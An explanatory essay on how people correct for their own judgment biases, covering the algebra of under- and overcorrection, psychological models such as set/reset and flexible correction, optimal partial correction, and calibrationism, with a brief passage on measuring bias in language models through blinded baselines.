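# Correcting for one's own bias: naive theories, overcorrection and what they predict for AI

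## Correcting for bias and the ways it goes wrong

Bias correction is the attempt to remove an unwanted influence from one's own judgment. People do it whenever they suspect that something irrelevant has affected them, and psychologists have run experiments on it since at least the 1970s. Correcting can make a judgment more or less accurate, because the person has to guess the size and direction of the influence.

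A teacher is marking an essay by a pupil she dislikes. She would give it 62 out of 100 if she did not know who wrote it, but her dislike lowers the mark she has in mind to 54. That eight-point drop is a **bias**, a systematic shift in a judgment caused by something the judge would not want to affect it. If she notices her dislike, suspects that it has lowered the mark, and adds a few points back, she is making a **correction**. The number of points she adds depends on her **naive theory of bias**, her belief about which way, and how strongly, something biases her judgment. If she thinks her dislike lowered the mark by three points, she awards 57, which is still too low. If she thinks it lowered the mark by fifteen, she awards 69, which is more than she would give a stranger for the same essay.

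People cannot correct for a bias just by ignoring the information that may have caused it. Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002) give an example in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*. Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm, interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race influenced her. Looking inward does not settle the question, since people often know what impression they have formed without knowing how they formed it, and she cannot go back to not knowing his race. Christian and Mazor (2026) conclude in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that because people cannot un-know a fact, they have to offset whatever bias they believe it has produced.

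Suppose a colleague has already pencilled a mark of 40 on the cover of the essay. That number is an **anchor**, a number seen before an estimate that pulls the estimate towards itself. If the head of department tells the teacher before she starts that pencilled marks tend to pull second markers' marks towards them, she has received a **forewarning**. Psychologists call it **assimilation** when a judgment is pulled towards its context and **contrast** when it is pushed away. If the teacher's low opinion of the pupil lowers the mark, that is assimilation. If she then adds back too much, the disliked pupil ends up with a higher mark than a stranger would get for the same essay, which is contrast. Contrast can also arise without any correction, as when an ordinary essay looks weak because the teacher has just read a brilliant one. A teacher who suspected that kind of bias would correct towards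 the context.

Bias here means the difference between a judgment and what the same judge would have said without a particular influence. The unbiased judgment may itself be mistaken. If a teacher would have given a student 62 without disliking them, 62 is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the dislike, even though every other teacher in the school might find it too harsh. This fits the definition of bias correction in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) as an attempt to remove influences that people see as illegitimate or unwanted. Other researchers use the word "bias" differently. In statistics, it means the average value of an estimate, over many samples, minus the true value. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, Hahn and Harris (2014) found psychologists using it for almost opposite things, including outright error and mere selective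 attention.

According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), people can correct for a bias only if they look for a possible bias and find one, have or form a theory of its direction and size, and are both willing and able to act on that theory. This account rests on Wegener and Petty's flexible correction model, the theory that people correct in either direction, depending on their naive theory of the bias. On this view, people correct for the bias they perceive, which may differ from the actual bias. Most of the ways correction goes wrong result from that difference.

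### The arithmetic of correction

Simple algebra makes the gap precise. Write *T* for the unbiased judgment and *b* for the bias. The judgment that comes to mind is

*J* = *T* + *b*.

A judge who believes that the bias is *b*\* subtracts that amount and reports *J* − *b*\*. Substituting for *J* gives *T* + *b* − *b*\*, so the error that remains is

(*J* − *b*\*) − *T* = *b* − *b*\*.

The unbiased judgment cancels out, so the remaining error depends only on how far the judge's belief about the bias differs from the actual bias.

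Suppose a buyer would value a second-hand bicycle at 100 pounds, but first sees an asking price of 300, so 120 comes to mind instead. Here *T* = 100 and *b* = 20. The first four rows below show what happens under different beliefs about how much the asking price changed the valuation. In the fifth row, the asking price had no effect. In the last row, it lowered the valuation, perhaps because the buyer found it absurd, but the buyer believes it raised the valuation.

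| Actual bias *b* | Judgment before correction | Believed bias *b*\* | Reported answer | Remaining error | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 5 | 115 | +15 | Undercorrection |
| 20 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 0 | Exact correction |
| 20 | 120 | 30 | 90 | −10 | Overcorrection |
| 20 | 120 | 50 | 70 | −30 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | −20 | Unneeded correction |
| −20 | 80 | 20 | 60 | −40 | Wrong-direction correction |

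**Undercorrection** is a correction in the right direction that is smaller than the bias. **Overcorrection** is larger than the bias and leaves an error in the opposite direction. An **unneeded correction** creates a bias where there was none, and a correction in the wrong direction adds to the existing bias.

These mistakes are not equally harmful. Without any correction the error has size |*b*|, and with one it has size |*b* − *b*\*|. Correcting therefore helps only when |*b* − *b*\*| < |*b*|. For a positive bias this means that *b* − *b*\* must lie between −*b* and *b*, which is the same as

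0 < *b*\* < 2*b*.

With a bias of 20, any belief between 0 and 40 brings the answer closer to 100. The buyer who believes the bias is 30 overcorrects to 90, but that answer is off by only 10, while the uncorrected answer was off by 20. A belief of 40 gives an answer of 80, which is also off by 20, and any higher belief makes the answer worse than no correction would. For a negative bias, correction helps when *b*\* is between 2*b* and 0. When there is no bias, any correction makes the answer worse.

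So a finding that people overcorrected does not by itself show that they should not have tried. The social theorist Jon Elster was more pessimistic. In a note in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), reproduced on the blog Overcoming Bias, he held that deliberate attempts at debiasing are of little value because people easily fall into insufficient, unnecessary or excessive correction. But insufficient correction is always better than none, and excessive correction is better than none if it is less than twice the size of the bias. Only unnecessary correction always makes the judgment worse. Whether trying is worthwhile therefore depends on how large people's corrections are compared with their biases, and on how often they correct for biases they do not have.

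The algebra also makes sense of the mixed results from studies that warned people about a potential bias or drew attention to it. Wilson and Brekke surveyed these studies in a 1994 article quoted in Econlib (2010). In some studies the bias disappeared, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. These effects, which Wilson and Brekke called "seemingly contradictory", can be consistent with one another. If a warning prompts people to correct without telling them by how much, the result will vary with the beliefs they bring to the task and the size of the bias in that experiment.

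Experience does not always correct those beliefs either. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) models a decision-maker who estimates the bias in her predictions from records of past cases. In one example, an entrepreneur's predictions are right on average across all projects, but she has records only of the projects she carried out. She chose those projects because her predictions for them were high, and some of those predictions were high only by chance. The predictions in her records are therefore higher than the results on average, and she subtracts the average difference from every new prediction, even though her predictions as a whole are not biased.

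The formula treats the bias as a fixed amount added to the judgment, but some biases may grow with the quantity being estimated. It also assumes that the judge subtracts all of the believed bias, although someone who is unsure of it may have good reason to subtract only part.

### Finding the unbiased judgment

To tell whether someone has overcorrected, a researcher needs an estimate of *T*, because the same pair of answers can fit every row of the table. Suppose the buyer first thinks of 120 and then reports 90, and both numbers are on record. The correction is 30. If the unbiased valuation is 100, the bias was 20 and the buyer has overcorrected by 10. If it is 80, the bias was 40 and the buyer has undercorrected by 10. An unbiased valuation of 90 makes the correction exact, one of 120 makes it unnecessary, and one of 130 means the buyer moved in the wrong direction.

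One way to estimate *T* is to use a control group that makes the same judgment without seeing the biasing information. The law-review article *Overcorrection* (2004) describes a study of this form. Participants evaluated two job candidates. One had two positive letters of recommendation. The other had these and a third, negative letter, which later turned out to be irrelevant. Without the negative letter, the two candidates had the same evidence behind them, so the first candidate's rating is the baseline for the second's. Participants rated the second candidate as better, which means they had corrected by more than the letter's effect on their judgment.

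A control group has a limit, however, which is that it shows only the average error. Return to the bicycle, with a bias of 20, and suppose that half of the buyers believe the asking price had no effect while the other half believe that it added 40. The first half report 120 and the second half report 80. Their average is 100, exactly what a control group would say, and the correction looks perfect. Yet every buyer is off by 20, as far as if nobody had corrected. Hahn and Harris give the standard formula for this situation:

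mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The divided group has a bias of 0 and a variance of 400, while a group in which everyone reports 120 has a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 0. Both groups have a mean squared error of 400, but only the second looks biased when compared with a control group. An average overcorrection also doesn't identify who overcorrected, because a few people with very large corrections can produce it while the rest undercorrect.

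Many experiments on correction have no neutral control group and compare two groups that the researchers have biased in opposite directions. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues did this in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (1993). Students classified tones as high or low and wrote down words that came with them. For some students a few of the words meant "friendly" or "helpful", and for others they meant "dishonourable". The students then heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant who passes exam questions to a friend in trouble, and rated how likeable he was on a nine-point scale. Students who went straight to the story rated him 6.10 after the friendly words and 4.95 after the dishonourable ones, which is assimilation. Students who first answered questions that reminded them of the tone task rated him 5.60 after the friendly words and 6.95 after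 the dishonourable ones, which is contrast.

No group heard only neutral words, so *T*, the unbiased rating, is unknown. If friendly words raised the ratings and dishonourable words lowered them, *T* lies between 4.95 and 6.10. The reminded students who had heard dishonourable words gave 6.95, so on average they went at least 0.85 too far. The reminded students who had heard friendly words gave 5.60, which is inside the range and could be too high, too low or exactly right. Even the conclusion that the first group overcorrected is rough, because each group had only about twenty students and the reasoning assumes that the reminder affected the ratings only by prompting correction. When judges scored the students' free descriptions of Thomas, the reminder removed the difference between the groups without reversing it. Strack and colleagues had not predicted the reversal in the ratings, and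 they proposed deliberate correction only as a plausible explanation.

Petty and colleagues note the same gap in one of their own experiments, in which students read a proposal from either a likeable or a dislikeable speaker. The experiment had no third group that knew nothing about the speaker, so the researchers could not tell whether liking had raised support, dislike had lowered it, or both.

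The other way to estimate *T* is to get it from the same judge, without the biasing information. Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, has long done this. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, explain the procedure, called the "memory design", with a question about how many keys a piano has. A participant guesses 50. She then learns that the answer is 88, and when the researcher asks what she originally guessed, she says 80. Her recorded unbiased judgment is 50, so the remaining error is 30. If she had said 40, the researcher would know that she in particular had overcorrected. The example also shows why *T* must not be confused with the truth, since her biased answer of 80 is closer to the real number of keys than her unbiased answer of 50.

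The method works only if the judge answers before seeing the biasing information, which is often no longer possible. In what Bernstein and colleagues call the "hypothetical design", participants learn the answer first and then estimate what they would have said without it. They gave no earlier answer to that question, so the researcher has to use questions whose answers the participants never learned as the comparison. An earlier answer can also influence the later one. A teacher who marks an essay anonymously and then again with the name attached may remember the first mark, in which case the second is little evidence of how well she can correct for bias.

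Ms. Green has no earlier answer, because she met the candidate only once and knew his race when she did. Christian and Mazor conclude that in people it is impossible to establish a bias in a single case. A language model is different because a researcher can give it the same case twice, with and without the biasing information, and nothing carries over from the first run to the second. The answer given without the information is a **blinded baseline**, and comparing the other answer with it shows the direction and size of the bias in each decision. Christian and Mazor built theirs from 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, by deleting all mention of race and gender and writing "they" for "he" or "she". The baseline's accuracy depends on these edits. If the new pronoun changes the model's answer for some reason unrelated to gender, the difference between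 the two runs will include that change.

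## Psychological theories of how people correct

The algebra of correction takes the believed bias, *b*\*, as given. Psychologists have tried to explain where that belief comes from, and some doubt that people correct by subtracting an amount. In Leonard Martin's set/reset model and Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless's inclusion/exclusion model, people change their mental picture of what they are judging. In Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke's account of mental contamination and Wegener and Petty's flexible correction model, people adjust the judgment itself, based on their beliefs about the bias.

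To compare the theories, suppose a teacher has just reread an essay from last term that earned her pupil Leo an 87. She now has to mark his new essay on its own merits. It has a strong opening, which she would give 74, and three weaker sections worth 58 each. If she had never seen the old essay, she would average the four and award 62. The old essay could bias her upward, if she reads the new one generously as the work of a gifted pupil, or downward, if the new one disappoints her by comparison.

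### Set/reset

Martin first worked out the idea in his doctoral dissertation, *Categorization and Differentiation* (1983). Other psychologists had suggested that a judgment moves towards a context that resembles the target and away from one that does not. Martin kept the context and the target the same and varied only whether people had finished the first task. Forty-four students wrote sentences to match the mood of cheerful or gloomy statements. Half finished their set, while the experimenter moved the others on midway. They all then read the same description of a man called Donald, whose behaviour could seem adventurous or reckless, and rated him on a six-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more reckless. The interrupted students gave him 2.4 after cheerful statements and 4.5 after gloomy ones, which is assimilation. The students who had finished gave him 3.4 and 2.4, which is contrast.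 Martin concluded that a reaction still under way blends into the next judgment, whereas people who have finished with a reaction try to distinguish the next one from it. Like Strack and colleagues, he had no neutral group.

Martin and his colleagues later turned this into a model of correction. Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1997), in *Context Effects at Encoding and Judgment in Consumption Settings*, describe its steps:

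1. People react to the target in line with whatever the context has brought to mind.
2. They may then ask whether this reaction is an appropriate basis for judging the target, because they want to report their own feelings about it.
3. If they decide that it is not, they try to partial out the part that came from the context. Martin calls this resetting.
4. They check what is left of the reaction in the same way.

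Resetting tends to go too far. Bless and Schwarz (2010) explain in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects* that people find it hard to separate their reaction to the context from their reaction to the target, so they may discard thoughts that the target itself prompted. Suppose the teacher's admiration for Leo's old essay enters her judgment of the new one as a fifth item, worth 87, and raises the average from 62 to 67. She then realises that some of her admiration is left over from last term and tries to discard it. But she also admires the new opening, and the two feelings are hard to tell apart. If she discards both, only the three weaker sections remain and she awards 58.

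The teacher overcorrected because she could not tell which reactions belonged to which essay, not because she overestimated the bias, as in the algebra. She may have had no idea how large the bias was. On this model, overcorrection should be largest when the target prompts reactions much like those left over from the context. If nothing in the new essay had impressed her, she would have had little to remove by mistake.

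Correction always moves away from the context, because people start by assimilating and then take something out. This requires effort, and Bless and Schwarz report that blatant reminders stopped producing contrast when people were busy with a second task. A teacher with thirty more essays to mark would probably leave Leo's at 67. In this example, her more careful colleague awards 58, which is only one mark closer to 62.

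Meyers-Levy and Tybout add that the effort needed to correct depends on the material. An earlier study by Meyers-Levy and Sternthal used an advertisement for a new restaurant that mentioned the previous occupant of the site. Readers' opinion of the previous occupant carried over to the new restaurant if it had also been a restaurant. When it had been a clothes shop, readers who thought little about the advertisement still assimilated, but those who thought harder showed contrast. Meyers-Levy and Tybout propose that an influence unrelated in meaning to the target, such as a mood left over from a television drama, is easier to recognise as irrelevant. They also expect people to correct less while still working out what kind of product they are looking at, because both tasks draw on the same attention.

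### Inclusion/exclusion

Schwarz and Bless proposed their model in 1992, in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*. In their model, evaluating something requires two mental pictures, one of the target and one of the standard people compare it to. People build both on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily. Information they include in the picture of the target produces assimilation, while information they exclude from it can produce contrast.

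Bless and Schwarz describe two forms of contrast. In a subtraction effect, people leave something good out of their picture of the target, which makes the target look worse. They count Martin's resetting as an example. In a comparison effect, the excluded information becomes part of the standard for judging the target. If the teacher sets last term's essay aside, she may still measure the new one against it. Subtraction affects only the mark for Leo's essay, but a higher standard should also lower the marks of every classmate whose essay she reads next.

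Whether people include information in a judgment depends on three questions, which Bless and Schwarz call filters. People ask whether the information came to mind for an irrelevant reason, whether it is representative of what they are judging, and whether using it would suit the conversation. Only the first question concerns a suspected bias. Bless and Schwarz illustrate the second with someone who thinks of Richard Nixon and then judges how trustworthy politicians are in general. That person will include Nixon and rate politicians as less trustworthy. If they judge Newt Gingrich instead, they cannot include Nixon, because Nixon and Gingrich are different people, and Gingrich seems more trustworthy by comparison.

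The third filter explains a result from a survey on happiness. When people rated their marriage and then their life as a whole, the two ratings correlated at 0.67. When the interviewer introduced both questions together, as two areas of life, the correlation fell to 0.18. Bless and Schwarz attribute the drop to people not wanting to repeat themselves, and so leaving their marriage out of the second answer. As a result, unhappily married people reported more satisfaction with life than those who had no prompt to leave it out. People who were not correcting for a bias thus produced the same pattern as an overcorrection.

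In *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, Brewer and Chapman (2003) discuss another case of contrast that correction probably doesn't explain. In a 1978 experiment by Marsh and Parducci, participants rated the morality of 27 behaviours mixed in with 29 others, which were especially good or especially bad depending on the group. Participants rated the 27 as more moral when the others were bad. Because the two sets were mixed together, they could hardly have noticed an influence to correct for. However, Brewer and Chapman's own results raise a problem for the idea that a changed standard affects everything people judge by it, because contrast appeared only in the first of several targets. The standard may not last, but then contrast wouldn't affect the second and third essays the teacher grades after Leo's.

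The size of the effect depends on how much information there is and how extreme it is. If the picture of the target works like an average, adding an 87 to four items averaging 62 raises the average to 67, while adding it to nine such items raises the average only to 64.5. So a teacher who took in more of the new essay would have less to correct. Subtraction works the same way, so dropping one strong paragraph matters less when she has many others in mind.

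The model's account of effort only partly matches that of set/reset. Checking where a thought came from takes attention, so tired or distracted people should more often assimilate. But some exclusions take almost no effort. People can easily see that Nixon is not Gingrich, and Bless and Schwarz cite experiments in which people showed contrast to examples flashed too briefly for them to notice.

### Mental contamination

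*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* repeats Wilson and Brekke's 1994 definition of mental contamination as unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that leads to unwanted judgments, emotions or behaviour. On their account, people remove contamination only if they are aware of the bias, are motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

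The teacher reaches the correct mark of 62 only if she meets all four conditions. If she does not notice the old essay's influence, or notices but does not mind, the mark stays at 67. It also stays there if she knows it is five marks too high but cannot stop seeing the essay as gifted. If she notices, cares and is able to adjust, but thinks the influence was two marks, she awards 65. If she thinks it was twelve, she awards 55, which is seven marks too low, so meeting three of the four conditions can produce a larger error than meeting none.

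In a passage quoted in Econlib, Wilson and Brekke describe overcorrection in research on priming, in which an experimenter brings an idea to mind before people make a judgment. People with kindness on their minds usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. But when they realise that an arbitrary event put the idea there, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without the priming.

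This is why Wilson and Brekke would rather avoid exposure than repair the judgment afterwards. If the teacher leaves last term's folder closed and has a colleague cover the names, she only needs to suspect in advance that the old essay might affect the mark. To repair the mark afterwards, she would have to estimate in which direction the essay had moved it and by how much, which is hard to do by introspection. But avoidance doesn't help with influences that nobody foresaw, and it isn't always possible. Ms. Green could not have interviewed her candidate face to face without learning his race. Sometimes the information is also useful for another purpose, such as telling Leo whether he has improved.

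### The flexible correction model

Wegener and Petty's model has similar steps, but they are conditions for making any correction, even a wrong one. Wilson and Brekke require the judge to know the direction and size of the bias, whereas Wegener and Petty require only that the judge have a theory about it, and a false theory can prompt a correction just as well as a true one.

The judge must first be motivated and able to search for bias. Petty and colleagues stress that this motivation is more specific than wanting to be accurate. In one experiment they describe, students saw an advertisement during a television programme that had put some of them in a good mood. Making the product more relevant to the students led them to think harder about the advertisement, but the mood still affected their attitudes, now by giving them more favourable thoughts about the product. Similarly, a teacher who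 reads Leo's essay twice, with great care, may just find more signs of talent in it.

The person must then find a possible source of bias. Mussweiler and Neumann suggest in *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) that people are more likely to miss an influence when its source resembles the source of their thoughts about the target. The teacher might easily notice that a sunny morning has made her generous, but find it harder to notice the influence of another essay by the same pupil. A warning may make up for this, depending on its wording. *The smell of bias* (1998) reports three studies with 333 undergraduates. Students told outright that something was biasing them corrected in every condition, while students told to correct only if they felt a bias did so only when its source was obvious. Diederik Stapel, one of the paper's authors, later admitted to fabricating data in other work, so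 the result needs independent confirmation.

Once she has found a possible source of bias, the judge needs a theory of the direction and size of its influence. She may already have one or form one on the spot. Finally, she needs the motivation and ability to act on that theory. In the algebra, *b*\* comes from this theory.

The model's most distinctive claim is that people correct away from the context if they think it has pulled their judgment towards itself, and towards the context if they think it has pushed their judgment away. Bless and Schwarz give an example of correction towards the context, in which someone rates the weather in Hawaii and then the weather in the American Midwest. They are inclined to give the Midwest a 3, but suspect that it seems so poor only because Hawaii is so much better, so they raise the rating to 5, which is closer to Hawaii's. If Hawaii had lowered the rating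 by only one point, they have overcorrected, and the result is assimilation.

The same can happen to the teacher. Suppose the old essay made Leo's new one look weak, so she first thought of giving it 57. If she believes the old essay lowered her mark by five, she adds five and awards 62. Now suppose the old essay had actually raised her mark to 67, but she holds the same belief. She adds five again and awards 72. A colleague who also starts at 67, but believes an old essay raises the mark for a new one by ten, takes ten off and awards 57.

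Effort plays a different role here than in set/reset. In an earlier article (1993), Petty and colleagues objected that researchers had treated contrast as the more effortful outcome because they had studied people correcting for assimilation. When the initial bias is contrast, it remains if people make no effort, and correcting for it may produce assimilation. Petty and colleagues also distinguish the effort of correcting from that of examining the evidence, since someone can weigh every argument in an essay without asking what else has affected her. They expect new corrections to take some effort, but think familiar ones can come to require less effort and awareness.

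Because people need only believe that they are biased in order to correct, they can correct for a bias they don't have. In a study by Petty and colleagues, students who had thought hard about a speech corrected for a liking that had not affected them, and a disliked speaker ended up more persuasive than a liked one. The flexible correction model also covers more kinds of influence than theories in which people subtract reactions that they trace to the context. *The Flexible Correction Model* (Chien, Wegener and colleagues, 2014) draws this contrast and notes that the subtraction theories were a response to the assimilation typical of early priming experiments. *Setting aside mood-biased thoughts and judgements* (Chien, Hsiao and colleagues, 2019) adds that people can correct for anything they perceive as biasing, even if it does not fit easily into a mental picture of a target or a standard.

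### Where the predictions part

Suppose the old essay has raised the mark the teacher has in mind to 67, and she starts to suspect that it biased her. The table shows what three of the models predict will happen next.

| Situation | Set/reset | Inclusion/exclusion | Flexible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks old work makes new work look better | Mark falls | Mark falls | Mark falls |
| She thinks old work makes new work look worse | Mark falls | Mark falls | Mark rises |
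| She is too tired to correct | Mark stays high | Mark stays high, unless the old essay becomes the standard | Mark stays high |
| She goes on to mark the rest of the class | No change | Marks fall if the old essay has become the standard | Marks change only if she thinks they are biased too |

Wilson and Brekke's account predicts the same directions of correction as flexible correction, since a judge who is wrong about the direction of a bias will adjust the wrong way. All the theories make the same prediction for the first row, which most early priming experiments resemble, but their predictions differ for the second. If two groups of teachers hold opposite beliefs about an old essay, set/reset gives no reason for them to correct in opposite directions, because what they remove depends on which reactions they attribute to that essay.

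But more than one account may be right. Bless and Schwarz accept that people sometimes correct a finished judgment by using a theory of the bias. They expect this mainly when someone notices the influence after making an initial judgment, or has no untainted information to build a new picture from. Someone who notices earlier is more likely to change the picture. On this view, a teacher who remembers the old essay before she starts reading would set it aside, but if she already had a mark in mind, she would add or take off points. Bless and Schwarz wrote in 2010 that nobody had yet tested this systematically.

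### Is the flexible correction model too flexible?

A theory that allows correction in either direction, and by any amount, risks being able to explain any result. The students in the first section, for example, rated Thomas as more likeable after a reminder of the dishonourable words. A defender of the model can say that they believed the words had lowered their ratings and adjusted upwards by too much. If the ratings had fallen, the defender could say that the students believed the words had raised them. If the ratings had not changed, the defender could say that the students never noticed the words, or did not care. If the only evidence for the belief is the correction it is supposed to explain, no result could count against the model.

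Wegener and Petty's answer is to measure the beliefs first, in people who take no part in the correction experiment. Suppose one group of teachers reads a description of the marking situation and says, on average, that a brilliant old essay makes a new one look five marks worse. Other teachers then mark Leo's new essay. Those who never see the old essay give it 62, and those who see it without any instruction give it 67. A last group sees the old essay and is told to remove its influence. If they share the first group's beliefs, flexible correction predicts that they will add five marks and award about 72, while set/reset predicts a mark below 67. Because Wegener and Petty would have made their prediction before seeing the marks, they would find a result of 58 hard to explain.

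Petty and colleagues report that naive theories often predict the direction and size of corrections. This answers the objection only partly, even where researchers have measured the theories. Petty and colleagues also hold that a theory can affect people without their awareness, and that people need not know which of several theories they used. If a measured belief fails to predict a correction, a defender can therefore suppose that another belief guided it. People may also form a theory only once they are in the situation, so a group that merely read a description of it might report a different theory.

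Opposite individual beliefs can also disappear in an average, as the bicycle buyers' errors did in the average valuation. Researchers can ask the same teachers for their beliefs some weeks beforehand and compare each teacher's correction with that teacher's own belief, but asking may make them look for a bias they would have missed. The measured-belief test is therefore most convincing when most people agree on the direction of the bias and the instruction names its source, so that nobody can explain a failed prediction by saying that people hadn't noticed the bias.

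The inclusion/exclusion model faces much the same objection, because a researcher who sees contrast can always say that people excluded something. Bless and Schwarz admit that researchers cannot always trace an effect to one filter, and that the model may need more filters. Their best defence is to control inclusion directly. In one study, Bless and Wänke asked some people to pick two "typically favorable" television shows from a list and others to pick two "atypically favorable" ones. Both groups picked the same shows, but the group that picked them as typical rated television in general more highly. The researchers had decided beforehand which group would include the shows, so they did not have to infer it from the ratings.

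## How much correction is rational when the bias is uncertain

The theories in the last section describe how people correct for bias, but not how much they should. That is hard to decide for someone who has good evidence of being biased but only a rough idea of the bias's size. A bicycle buyer who suspects that the asking price has raised her valuation could subtract all of the suspected bias, part of it, or none.

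### The best proportional correction

Suppose the buyer's belief about the bias is right on average but usually off in any one case. Write it as *b*\* = *b* + *u*, where *u* is her mistake. Assume that *u* averages zero, has variance *v* and is independent of *b*, so that her mistakes follow the same pattern whether the bias is large or small. She subtracts only a fraction *w* of what she believes the bias to be. The error that remains is

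*b* − *w*(*b* + *u*) = (1 − *w*)*b* − *wu*.

Square this and average it over many valuations. The cross term drops out, because *u* averages zero whatever the bias is, and what is left is

expected squared error = (1 − *w*)²E[*b*²] + *w*²*v*,

where E[*b*²] is the average of the squared bias. The first term comes from the bias she fails to remove, and the second from the mistakes she brings in by correcting. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives −2(1 − *w*)E[*b*²] + 2*wv* = 0, so the best fraction is

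*w* = E[*b*²] / (E[*b*²] + *v*).

For example, suppose the asking price adds 20 pounds to her valuation half the time and nothing the other half, so E[*b*²] = 200. Suppose also that her belief about the bias is 10 pounds too high or 10 pounds too low, equally often, so *v* = 100. The best fraction is then 200/300, or two-thirds. The table shows the four equally likely cases.

| Actual bias | Believed bias | Error, no correction | Error, full correction | Error, two-thirds correction |
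|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | +20 | −10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | +20 | +10 | +13.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −6.7 |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +6.7 |
| Mean squared error | | 200 | 100 | 67 |

Full correction halves the mean squared error, and two-thirds correction cuts it to a third. But two-thirds correction leaves an average error of +3.3, while full correction leaves an average of zero. A researcher who compared these buyers with a control group would conclude that the two-thirds group had undercorrected, even though its answers were closer to the unbiased ones than the full-correction group's were. Average undercorrection in an experiment is weak evidence that people should have corrected more.

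A buyer who also knows that asking prices add 10 pounds on average can do better still by starting from 10 and moving only part of the way towards her belief about the present case. The best fraction to move is the variance of the bias divided by the sum of that variance and *v*, which here is 100/200, or half. She takes off 20 when she believes the bias is 30, 10 when she believes it is 10, and nothing when she believes it is −10. Her mean squared error falls to 50 and her average error to zero.

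If her beliefs are less accurate, full correction can be worse than none. With *v* = 300, the expected loss is 300 with full correction and 200 with no correction. The best fraction is now 0.4, which reduces the loss to 120. Any fraction between zero and twice the best one beats no correction on average, so a buyer who has little idea how accurate her beliefs are can still gain by correcting a little.

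### When the theory of the bias is itself biased

All this assumed that the buyer is as likely to overestimate the bias as to underestimate it. Suppose instead that she always believes the bias is twice its true size. If she subtracts that whole amount, the error goes from *b* to −*b* and the mean squared error stays at 200, so full correction is no better than none. Subtracting half that amount would remove the bias completely.

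The more general formula drops the assumption about her mistakes. The expected squared error is E[*b*²] − 2*w*E[*bb*\*] + *w*²E[*b*\*²], and the best fraction is

*w* = E[*bb*\*] / E[*b*\*²].

The best correction is half the estimated bias for someone whose estimate is always double the true bias, and twice the estimate for someone whose estimate is always half of it. So being unsure doesn't always call for correcting by less than the estimate. If a person tends to underestimate the bias and also makes random errors, the underestimation calls for a larger correction and the random errors call for a smaller one. For example, if E[*b*²] = 200 and her estimate is half the true bias plus random error with a variance of 50, the two adjustments cancel and correcting by the full estimate is exactly right.

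### Matching confidence to reliability

Philosophers have debated a similar problem, in which the judgment is a belief that is either true or false. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White asks whether people should treat the outputs of their own faculties like the readings of a more or less reliable instrument. Calibrationists think they should, at least to the extent that a person's credence (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) should match how reliable she expects her judgment to be.

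Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, borrows a case from Adam Elga. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that at her altitude she is at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots in her position get such calculations right only half the time. Calibrationists say her credence that she has enough fuel should drop to 0.5. They add that she must estimate her reliability independently of the reasoning that is in doubt. Otherwise she could reply that she has checked the figures, they show enough fuel, and so this must be one of the times when the pilot gets it right.

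If she doesn't know how reliable she is, then on the version of the view that White discusses, she should average the possible reliabilities, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. If she is equally likely to be 90% reliable or 50% reliable, her credence should be 0.7. This credence also minimizes expected squared error. When a conclusion has a 70% chance of being right, a credence of *c* has an expected squared error of 0.7(1 − *c*)² + 0.3*c*², which is lowest at *c* = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. If she started at 0.9, the expected error would be 0.25 whether she stayed there or dropped to 0.5. So the limit from the first section applies to confidence too, and a correction twice as large as it should be is no better than no correction. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) derives a more general equation for adjusting confidence when the evidence about one's own reliability is uncertain.

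Someone can learn that their judgement is unreliable without learning which way it errs. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, describe an anaesthetist, Anton, who concludes that his patient needs dose B rather than dose A. The hospital chef then confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors in this state choose the right dose only 60% of the time. Anton now has reason to be less sure, but no reason to suspect that the mushrooms pushed him towards B in particular. If he had learned that they make doctors favour the larger dose, he could have corrected towards the smaller one.

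Calibrationism also needs to take into account what the person believed beforehand. Schoenfield's later paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) describes someone who is 0.8 confident that a wall in the next room is red. She looks and it seems red, but she then learns that her colour vision does no better than chance. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence should return to 0.8, not drop to 0.5, because an observation that carries no information shouldn't change it.

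The same idea applies to the bicycle buyer. Suppose similar bicycles are worth 90 pounds to her on average, with a variance of 50, and the error in her valuation after her best correction also has a variance of 50. Her best answer is then halfway between 90 and the corrected valuation. If she had no idea at all how far the asking price had shifted her valuation, she should ignore it and answer 90. The earlier formula could not lead her to ignore her valuation, because it only determined how much to subtract from it.

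Critics of calibrationism say that it makes rationality too easy. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine a colleague, Anna, who reads the same medical evidence badly and settles on dose A. If credence should match reliability, Anna is rational to be 0.6 confident in A, just as Anton is rational to be 0.6 confident in B, although only Anton read the evidence properly. Sliwa and Horowitz instead propose Evidential Calibration, which says the 0.6 should go to whichever dose the evidence really favours, so Anna should also be 0.6 confident in B.

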